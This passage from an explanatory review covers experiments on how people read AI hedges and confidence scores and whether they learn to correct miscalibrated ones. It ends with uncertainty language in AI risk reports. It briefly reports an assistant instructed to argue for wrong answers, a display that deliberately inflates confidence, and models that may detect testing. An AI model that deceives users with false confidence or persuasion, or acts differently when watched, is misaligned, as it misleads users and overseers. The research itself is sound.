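The choice of questions may have exaggerated participants' overconfidence. The researchers drew questions from the whole range of model confidence, so participants saw more answers the model was unsure of than they would in normal use. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment but on 85% of the larger set they came from. A participant who expected it to be right 85% of the time would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the gap in discrimination, because the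 model's own confidence distinguished right from wrong answers much better than participants did on the same questions.

### Longer answers and matched wording

In a second set of experiments, the model began each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step and with the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version contained only the answer and the statement of confidence. The extra words didn't help readers spot errors, as their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version. A long justification after a hedge could therefore cancel part of the hedge's effect.

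The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. Participants had seen all three phrases at every level of model confidence, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" at a confidence of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that. Matching closed about two-thirds of the gap in AUROC for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2.

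These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best cut-offs using the same data on which they measured the gains. GPT-3.5's improvement was a little over half as large when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, including poor ones.

Matching the wording improved participants' judgments, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

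We should expect this when people can't check the answer. Suppose a reader correctly infers that the model's answer to a four-option question has a 40% chance of being right, and she knows nothing else about the question. The other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each, so the model's answer is still her best choice. The employee with the contract table is in a better position because she can check the table against the contract.

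### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions.

The control group saw plain answers. In the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

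Participants in the control group agreed with 81% of the AI's answers and were 64% accurate. Agreement was 75% and accuracy 73% in the first-person group, compared with 78% and 68% in the impersonal group. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the control group. An exploratory analysis looked at the AI's right and wrong answers separately.

| | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
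|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% |
| Control group | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% |

The first-person group accepted about 52% of wrong answers, plain and hedged combined, compared with 67% in the control group. It accepted about 90% of right answers, no fewer than the control group did. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises the experiment as finding no gain in accuracy, but accuracy did improve with the first-person hedge.

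Because the hedges were random, participants must have found out which answers were wrong in some other way, most likely by checking. In the first-person group, they reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. These reports are only a rough guide, since participants said they had used the AI's linked sources for about two-thirds of answers but clicked a link for only about a third. The group without AI nearly always searched and was the most accurate, at 74%. That group might have lost its advantage if the AI had been right more than half the time.

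The difference between the two hedges is less clear than the overall results suggest. Participants in the impersonal group agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones, a statistically significant difference. Those in the first-person group agreed with 73% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the first-person hedge's advantage came from wrong answers without a hedge, which this group accepted less often than the other two groups did. Perhaps participants took "I'm not sure" as a reason to doubt the whole system and "It's not clear" as a reason to doubt only the hedged answer.

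Participants' comments fit that explanation. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, which would be a drawback for a product that is usually right.

A few participants thought the AI hedged to avoid liability or to seem more human. Their suspicion had some basis, because people hedge for similar reasons. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that speakers hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to protect their credibility in case they are wrong. A user who takes "I'm not sure" as politeness or legal caution has little reason to check the answer.

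In a 2025 study, Xu, Song and Lee found that a medium level of expressed uncertainty did better than a high or low level on every measure, however accurate the AI was. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers' confidence rose steadily as the wording went from "not sure" to "sure". Both findings can be true, because a phrase can produce good results overall without producing the highest confidence. But if a model always sounds "somewhat sure", its users can't tell which answers to reject.

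### The same phrase from a different system

How users interpret a phrase also depends on how the system usually talks. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, ran three experiments with 50 Americans each. Participants saw a question and only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…". They could rely on the answer without seeing it, or say that they would look it up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for choosing to look it up.

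In the first experiment, two AI systems used the same moderately confident phrases. One also used strong phrases such as "I'm certain it's…", and the other also used weak ones such as "It could be…". Participants relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when they came from the system that used strong phrases, and 57% of the time when they came from the one that used weak phrases. But they thought the system that used weak phrases was less competent, and 40% would work with it again, compared with 74% for the other system.

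Users seem to have judged each phrase against the ones around it. "I'm pretty sure" sounds weak after several answers that begin "I'm certain", and strong after several that begin "It could be". This could mislead them even if the model's phrases are perfectly calibrated. A model working on difficult contracts would often sound doubtful, so its users might put too much weight on an occasional "I'm pretty sure".

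The second experiment varied how friendly the system seemed. Participants relied on moderate phrases 47% of the time when the system was called Agent37821 and 49% when it had a human name, Gordon. A third system, Marvin, began about half of its replies with "I'm happy to help!" Participants relied on Marvin's moderate phrases 57% of the time after that greeting and 53% of the time overall, so the rate without the greeting must have been about 48%, close to Gordon's. Participants rated Marvin as much warmer than the other two systems but only slightly more competent.

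In the third experiment, participants relied on moderate phrases about 59% of the time for mathematics questions and 50% for law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation.

Participants never saw the answers, so these experiments can't show whether they accepted more wrong answers or more right ones. Relying more on a mathematics answer could be justified if the model is better at mathematics, but the extra reliance produced by a cheerful greeting is unjustified because a greeting is no evidence of accuracy.

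### Showing where the uncertainty lies

A single hedge applies to the whole answer, even if only one date in it is uncertain. More detailed displays are meant to solve this problem, but they did not in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment on medical questions. The table separates the answers the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
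|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% |

Colouring uncertain words raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. None of the displays significantly changed how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Some participants found the coloured words useful for deciding what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

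Scores for each reasoning step barely changed acceptance, but participants who saw them checked less. They searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty, and opened fewer links. The scores appeared in a diagram with the AI's claim in the middle and arguments for and against it around the edge, each with its own score. People may have felt that studying the diagram was itself a check. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had already summarised the key information. Only this group saw a diagram, so the layout alone could have reduced checking.

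The missed checks did not lower accuracy in this experiment, probably because checking was not very effective. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right. Missed checks would reduce accuracy more in a task like the contract table, where opening the source usually shows whether the answer is correct.

Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that a plain verbal hedge had the opposite effect on checking. When "I'm not sure…" was added to answers, participants opened the source for 70% of them, up from 30%. This was a pilot study with only six participants, so their estimate of the effect's size is unreliable, but its direction agrees with what Kim's participants reported. One plausible reason the formats differ is that a plain hedge leaves readers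 in doubt, while the diagram includes information that seems to resolve it.

Villavicencio's participants were also less trusting to begin with. Without an uncertainty display, they accepted 52% of wrong answers, while Kim's control group, tested in 2023, had accepted 67%. Nearly all of Villavicencio's participants had university degrees and experience with language models, and many said they already expected AI to make mistakes. Uncertainty displays may make less difference to such users.

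### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, whereas *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* examined hedges that mark real errors. In its experiment, reported in September 2026, 210 British adults read records of a puzzle game between a person and GPT-4.1. The person could see the target pattern and told the AI which of 24 similar pieces to place, but could not see what the AI had done. GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in 36% of the moves shown.

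Participants took the human player's place and said, for each move, how confident the AI sounded, how likely it was to have chosen the right piece, and what they would do next. Their options were to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction.

Each participant saw one of five versions. The first used the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. The second added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. The third also hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which the researchers could do only because they knew the answers. The fourth added hedges wherever GPT-4.1's uncertainty was high. The fifth kept the original messages but showed the board.

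| Version | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Estimated chance the piece was right | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Description | 86 | 67% | 79% | 57% |
| Description and well-placed hedges | 59 | 56% | 74% | 36% |
| Description and the AI's own hedges | 57 | 62% | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and visible board | 83 | 54% | 65% | 30% |

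People who saw the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The description helped people reject wrong moves, even though the AI sounded as confident as before. A player who asks for a pink spiral and reads that the AI has placed a blue one can see the mistake without a hedge. Asking only how confident the AI sounded would have missed this benefit, so it was useful to ask about correctness separately.

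Well-placed hedges further reduced how often participants accepted wrong moves, and only slightly reduced how often they accepted right ones. Participants who saw these hedges did about as well as those who could see the board.

**The AI's own hedges** made it sound equally doubtful but were much less useful. They marked 42 moves, 29 (69%) of which were wrong. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, hedges placed at random would have marked wrong moves almost as often. Participants accepted the right moves marked by these hedges 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge, as if its absence reassured them, though that difference could be chance. Overall, these hedges reduced acceptance of right moves at least as much as acceptance of wrong ones.

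A further test helps explain why the AI's hedges were so poorly placed. When the researchers filled the board with pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty hardly changed. A model often settled on the wrong piece instead of dividing its confidence among the similar ones. A model reading a contract with two similar payment schedules could make the same kind of error and answer confidently from the wrong schedule.

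### When is a general drop in acceptance worthwhile?

A hedge that makes people reject right and wrong answers alike can still be useful if errors are serious. We can estimate when it helps by applying the acceptance rates from the puzzle experiment to 100 contract tables, 20 of them wrong. We assume that employees check every table they don't accept, and that each check takes 5 minutes and finds any error. The last two columns give the total minutes spent on checks and lost to missed errors, when each missed error wastes 50 minutes and when it wastes 20.

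| Version or policy | Tables checked | Errors missed | Total, 50-minute errors | Total, 20-minute errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 21 | 16 | 889 | 419 |
| Description | 26 | 11 | 700 | 357 |
| Description and well-placed hedges | 34 | 7 | 533 | 314 |
| Description and the AI's own hedges | 42 | 10 | 711 | 410 |
| Check every table | 100 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Check no tables | 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 400 |

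If a missed error wastes 50 minutes, checking every table takes the least time overall, because the average chance of error, 20%, is twice the action threshold. Even hedges that mark only wrong tables don't beat that policy, since people still accept some of the marked tables. If a missed error wastes 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 25% and relying on the well-placed hedges takes the least time. Relying on the AI's own hedges then takes slightly more time than checking nothing.

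The figures are only illustrative, since people would probably accept more answers from a system that is right 80% of the time than from one that is right 36% of the time. But they show why we can't judge a hedge only by how often people accept wrong answers. People missed fewer errors with the AI's own hedges than with the description alone, but the extra checks used up all the time this saved.

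### Would professional overseers respond the same way?

None of these studies tested people who oversee AI systems for a living. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job, and Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people could not answer from memory. The participants in the puzzle experiment judged recorded games, so their decisions did not affect what happened next. No participant in any of the studies lost pay for accepting a wrong answer.

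Steyvers and colleagues found little sign that expertise helps people use a language model's hedges. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly separated GPT-3.5's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for other participants, which is not a reliable difference. But because participants rated their own knowledge, the comparison is weak evidence about an accountant reviewing accounts or a programmer reviewing code, who can check a hedged answer and correct it.

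Professional overseers also see far more output than these participants did. The longest experiment had 90 decisions in one sitting, and most had 40 or fewer. An overseer who has checked a thousand contract tables may have learned which kinds of contract the model gets wrong and begun to ignore its hedges on the rest.

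## Can overseers learn to correct a misleading confidence signal?

An overseer who works with one system for months has time to learn how reliable its numbers are. An employee who knew that 68% of the tables System C marks 8% contain an error would check them all, so the misleading number would do no harm. Alternatively, the developer could adjust the number to suit the employee. Researchers have tested both remedies.

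### Learning what a score is worth

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each had 50 trials to learn how far to trust an AI's confidence score. On each trial, they watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately whether their judgment was correct, and earned a cent if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, so accepting every answer was no better than guessing.

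Each participant saw one of four versions of the score.

| Version of the score | Best rule | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the experiment, which took about nine minutes, people who saw the overconfident or underconfident score did as well as those who saw the standard one. The reversed score, which was lower when the AI was right, was much harder to learn, even though it contained just as much information. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of those who saw it were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

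The task was unusually easy to learn. The scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, so someone who knew the best rule would have been correct 97% of the time. This corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99, far higher than the language model results that Yona and colleagues reviewed. With a weaker signal, each outcome is less informative, so learning should take longer.

### How the learning works

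Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model of how people convert a reported score into their own estimate that the AI is right. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. The model is

log-odds of the person's estimate = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the reported score.

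Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. The average participant started with a *b* of about 0.60 and a *w* of about 0.69, and so read a score of 50% as 65% and a score of 90% as 89%.

After each trial, the person compares her estimate with the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). She then changes *b* by a fraction of the difference. She changes *w* in the same way, but also multiplies the change by the log-odds of the score, so *w* changes most after extreme scores and not at all after a score of 50%.

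Suppose the overconfident AI reports 90% and is wrong. Our participant had put its chance of being right at 89%, so the difference is −0.89. In this group, the fraction after a mistake was 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, so her *b* falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and her *w* from 0.69 to 0.59. She will now read 90% as 82% and 50% as 55%. By the fiftieth trial, the group's average *b* had fallen to −1.9, and a participant with that *b* would read a score of 50% as 13%.

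To use the reversed score properly, people needed a negative *w*. Those who succeeded averaged −2.15. The others ended at almost exactly zero, having learned to ignore the score but not to interpret it in reverse. Ignoring a reversed score is better than following it, but it wastes the information the score carries. The model's predictions matched 75% of all judgments, so it leaves much individual behaviour unexplained.

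### When feedback is late, partial or missing

Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent. It may not happen at all, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the students found out the right answer after each one.

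In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95% of students if it had been right in every earlier conversation, and 61% if it had been wrong in every one. Students felt unsure about the fifth question, which made them easier to persuade. Across the experiments, people who got feedback followed consistently right assistants 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the right assistants 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48% of the time, so they had not learned to tell a good assistant from a bad one.

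Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life may arrive late, never arrive, or reflect many causes besides the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis add that generated text often has no single right answer to compare it with. The employee with the contract tables is better off, since each contract contains the right date. But if she files a table without checking it, she may hear about a mistake only months later, when a payment goes wrong, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

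Her own decisions also limit what she can learn. System C's figures never lead her to check a table, so she never discovers that they are too low. She could find out by checking ten randomly chosen tables marked 8%. This would take 50 minutes and turn up about seven errors, whereas she would expect fewer than one if the 8% were accurate.

People don't always revise their opinion of an AI's reliability, even when feedback is immediate. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants saw whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases they gave the same figure as before.

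Some of those unchanged figures were probably sensible. A person might believe the AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it succeed in 8 cases out of 10. By Bayes' rule, one more success would raise her estimate to 9/11, or 82%, a change she might not bother to report. A failure instead would lower it to 8/11, or 73%, which is harder to ignore. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their figure when the outcome was further from what they expected. They also warn that an unchanged figure doesn't prove an unchanged opinion.

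The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* learned under more realistic conditions. Experienced players could mute an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly and losing them points. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on, but 73% of the mutes came later than the best moment, as calculated in hindsight. In the rounds where teams could discuss the AI's suggestions, their wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament, though the topics also changed between rounds. The players can't have learned much from the confidence scores, which were little better than chance at showing who was right when a team and its AI disagreed.

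### Why a calibrated score may not be enough

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can keep a sensible person from making the best decisions when she has to combine it with her own opinion.

Suppose the employee glances at each contract before she sees the AI's score, and is more suspicious of messy contracts than of tidy ones. The AI reports a 12% chance of error for most messy contracts, and also for a few tidy ones that contain two payment schedules, which she doesn't notice at a glance. Over 1,000 tables, the errors fall like this:

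| | AI reports 2% | AI reports 12% | All tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy contract, low suspicion | 6 errors in 450 (1.3%) | 24 errors in 50 (48%) | 30 errors in 500 (6%) |
| Messy contract, high suspicion | 4 errors in 50 (8%) | 36 errors in 450 (8%) | 40 errors in 500 (8%) |
| All tables | 10 errors in 500 (2%) | 60 errors in 500 (12%) | 70 errors in 1,000 (7%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 2% of the tables it marks 2% are wrong, and so are 12% of those it marks 12%. Her suspicion is also reasonable, since messy contracts do produce more errors. With a threshold of 10%, she should check only the 50 tidy contracts marked 12%. The checks take 250 minutes and the 46 errors she misses waste another 2,300, for a total of 2,550 minutes.

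She is unlikely to find this rule, because it means filing the tables that both she and the AI flag as suspect while checking some that only the AI flags. Under Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's definition, a rational person who checks at a given level of suspicion and a given AI score would also check if either were higher. If such a person checks the tidy contracts marked 12%, she must also check the 450 messy ones. That is still the best rule open to her, but it takes 3,000 minutes.

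"Rational" has a narrow meaning here. The result applies to a person who has only her own judgment and the score, and who treats an increase in either as more reason to act, as most people would. Someone who had seen the table of errors could rationally follow the better rule.

The remedy is to make that habit safe. A score is aligned with a person's confidence if the true chance of error never falls when her suspicion or the score rises. Writing *h* for her suspicion and *a* for the AI's score, this means

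P(error | *h*, *a*) ≤ P(error | *h*′, *a*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *a* ≤ *a*′.

The example breaks this condition. Among tables marked 12%, the chance of error falls from 48% to 8% as her suspicion rises.

One way to meet the condition is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The system would then show 48% for the tidy contracts it used to mark 12%, 8% for all the messy ones and about 1% for the rest. The employee could take these figures at face value and check anything above 10%. The company would need enough tables with known errors, and she would have to record her suspicion before seeing each score. Two employees might see different figures for the same table because each score is calibrated for the person reading it.

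### Does alignment improve decisions?

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with 703 people and a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's estimate and could change their guess.

The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the least aligned group, if a pile had more red cards than the AI's estimate implied, players saw disproportionately few red cards. So for any given AI estimate, a player who felt more confident of red was more likely to be wrong.

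When players' first guess was wrong, those in the better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. The researchers took the first guess into account, but the groups had also seen different samples of cards, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A fourth group, which offers a cleaner test, saw the same kind of misleading cards as the least aligned group, but with scores that the researchers had realigned using data from 302 other players. This raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 points. The realignment reduced the largest violation from 20 points to 12, so a more complete one might help more.

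Alignment might also help people learn. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) compare how quickly a learner can find the best rule with and without alignment. In the card game, they sorted players' confidence into four levels, and the AI's estimate could take 13 values. Without alignment, a learner may have to work out the right decision for each of the 52 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs only four cut-offs on the AI's estimate, one for each level of her confidence.

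In general, with *H* levels of human confidence, *A* levels of AI confidence and *T* decisions, the total loss from mistakes made while learning can grow in proportion to √(*HAT*). Perfect alignment limits it to about √(*HT* log *T*), which doesn't depend on the number of AI confidence levels. The learners here were algorithms running on data from earlier human studies, so nobody has shown that people learn faster too. The proof also assumes that the learner always finds out what the right decision was. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave cases without that feedback for future work. For example, a bank never learns whether a customer it rejected would have repaid.

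### Displaying a deliberately wrong number

A realigned score is still calibrated, but Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave up calibration on purpose in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They first recorded how people changed their answers after seeing advice with a confidence score, on tasks such as dating paintings and recognising cities in photographs. They built a model of these responses, then searched for the display that would make the final answers most accurate. The resulting display left the advice unchanged but overstated its confidence.

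The researchers tested the display on new participants in the United States, and accuracy rose on nearly all four tasks. They then tried it on 100 people in Britain. Compared with the honest display, the inflated one raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, and it was much more accurate than most individuals. It was right on about 90% of the paintings, compared with about 64% for people working alone. People had been giving good advice too little weight, and exaggerating its confidence made them follow it more.

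Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the display can mislead users and that their methods aren't ready for practical use.

Distorting the figure may also fail with a different reader. Suppose the employee halves any risk figure she sees. If a table has a 12% chance of error, she reads the honest figure as 6% and files the table when she should check it. A system that doubles the figure to 24% corrects her mistake. But her colleague takes figures at face value and has a threshold of 20%. He should file the same table, but the doubled figure makes him check it. If a training course later cures the employee of halving, the doubled figures will make her check tables whose real chance of error is only 6%. Teaching the reader and distorting the display can therefore work against each other. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual answers and assumed that people's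 habits would stay the same.

### Explanations help on some tasks

A developer could leave the confidence number unchanged and add an explanation to help readers judge the answer, but explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and finally after seeing its explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the image.

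| | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy but not confidence, while the explanation improved only confidence. An experimenter who measured only confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanation helped and the answer did not.

Cohen and colleagues then compared kinds of support in two larger experiments, one with the visual puzzles and one with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In both, the AI was right on 60% of the questions. The table shows how often people found the right answer when the AI was wrong, for two of the kinds of support.

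| Shown with the AI's answer | Visual puzzles: correct overall | Visual puzzles: correct when the AI was wrong | Logic: correct overall | Logic: correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation by a language model | 57% | 16% | 73% | 48% |
| Probability of each possible answer | 61% | 38% | 47% | 35% |

On the visual puzzles, the differences between kinds of support were small enough to be due to chance. On the logic questions, people clearly did best with the language model's explanations. They scored 49% with the AI's answer alone and 56% with explanations by human experts. Only the language model's explanations clearly took them past the 60% they could have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. Each group had only 20 people, and different models produced the explanations in the two experiments, so the task may not be the only reason for the contrast. It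 is a plausible reason, though, because a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify than an argument about a passage, which readers can check against the passage itself.

For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the final answers would have been if a computer had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough above the next one, and kept the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. With this rule, people don't have to interpret the numbers, but nobody has tried it on a new group.

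Copying payment dates is more like the logic task, because the employee can compare an explanation with the contract. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations citing specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But the features that made teams trust an explanation, such as quotations, were not the ones that predicted whether the AI was right. If the model quotes a clause from the wrong payment schedule, the quotation may reassure the employee unless she opens the contract.

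## Should assessments of AI risk adopt the climate panel's vocabulary?

Governments and company boards use uncertainty reports by or about AI systems to decide whether to regulate a model, release it or switch it off. Some researchers think these assessments should follow the IPCC. Defining words numerically and rating the evidence separately, as the panel does, would clearly help. Its likelihood terms are less suitable, because they don't distinguish between probabilities below 1%, where some of the gravest AI risks may lie.

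### How current assessments express uncertainty

In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", but they don't give "likely" a number in the executive summary or introduction. They also call it "plausible" that progress up to 2030 could slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically. Those three outcomes cover almost every possibility, so calling them all plausible rules out very little. Using the IPCC's terms, they could have called all three "unlikely", at about 33% each, but at most one "likely". Their chapter on future capabilities adds four scenarios from the OECD.

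In July 2026 a panel of 40 scientists published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report's body has no defined scale for probability or confidence. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the press release from the United Nations (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is true whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.001% or 60%. A minister can learn from it that the risk isn't zero, but not whether the risk is high enough for her to act.

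Developers' own reports make narrower claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic rates "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It supports the "very unlikely" rating with four claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely", a phrase the IPCC scale doesn't include.

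Numbers would let a board check whether these claims add up. Suppose that "unlikely" means 33% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and that each line of evidence would lower the probability from 50% to that figure by itself. If the four lines are independent, we can multiply their odds:

1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/9, which is a probability of 10%.

That would just qualify as "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale. But if the four lines of evidence share a weakness, for example because the model can detect when it is being tested, the probability could be much closer to 33%. These figures are illustrative, and Anthropic may combine its evidence differently.

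Anthropic's overall risk rating has also changed. Its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the summary of its system card for two later models from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. In August it raised the overall rating itself to "low" after cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said the change "reflects our increased uncertainty".

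The new word doesn't show how much more probable Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, or how much less it trusts its earlier analysis. Greater doubt can itself raise the estimated probability, as in the earlier example of the ocean currents. The IPCC's separate scales would let the company report both changes. They wouldn't replace "low" entirely, because a likelihood term describes only how probable an outcome is, and a risk rating also depends on how bad it would be.

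### The case for adoption

In 2024 an AI safety researcher proposed that the field use the IPCC's likelihood terms by default, especially in public statements about risk. The researcher assumed that most public disagreement about AI risk comes from honest confusion, which clearer language could reduce. The researcher also pointed out that the IPCC had used its terms for decades in a field as controversial as AI, and that readers would benefit if both fields shared them.

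That long record includes the experiments in which readers misunderstood the terms and rarely opened the table of definitions, so it is evidence against adopting them as well as for it. A later suggestion was to drop the table and print a number after each phrase, as in "likely (75%)". This worked better in those experiments, though far from perfectly. It also makes a standard vocabulary less necessary, because a writer who prints the number can choose "a small chance (1–5%)" over "very unlikely", a negative phrase that encourages readers to dismiss the risk.

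Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants AI researchers to copy the IPCC's procedures as well as its language. NeurIPS is a leading AI conference. Bommasani thinks the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence well, but that the field has no established way to work out what its experts agree on. In the IPCC's working groups, authors argue until they agree instead of voting, and they use calibrated language to express any remaining uncertainty.

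Bommasani would start with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and whether governments should regulate models based on the computing power used to train them. NeurIPS could try this with a year-round working group, a special category of papers, or public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

Bommasani wrote this before the UN panel existed. The panel has a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. It could adopt common guidance on uncertainty before that report, whereas the IPCC had none until it was preparing its third assessment.

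### When the experts disagree

One objection is that a shared vocabulary can hide disagreement. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster by 2035 at 2% and five others put it at 60%. The average is 31%, which is "unlikely" on the IPCC scale, the same word that would apply if all ten had said 31%. A minister advised by the divided group should find out why its members disagree, but she can't tell from the word "unlikely" that they do. The United Nations report has a similar problem. It represents a "broad consensus" of its members, none of whom has to endorse every point, so readers don't know which points are in dispute.

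Bommasani acknowledges a related criticism of the IPCC, that seeking consensus favours expected outcomes with numerical estimates and can play down extreme ones. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. Bommasani points out that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, in reply to those who think AI researchers are too divided for any consensus. People who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree that they need better measurements, and on how to get them.

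This is a good reason to attempt consensus, but the resulting word can still hide disagreement. Publishing the spread of estimates makes that disagreement visible. The IPCC's rules include a rating for agreement, but authors have mostly left it out of the summaries that policymakers read.

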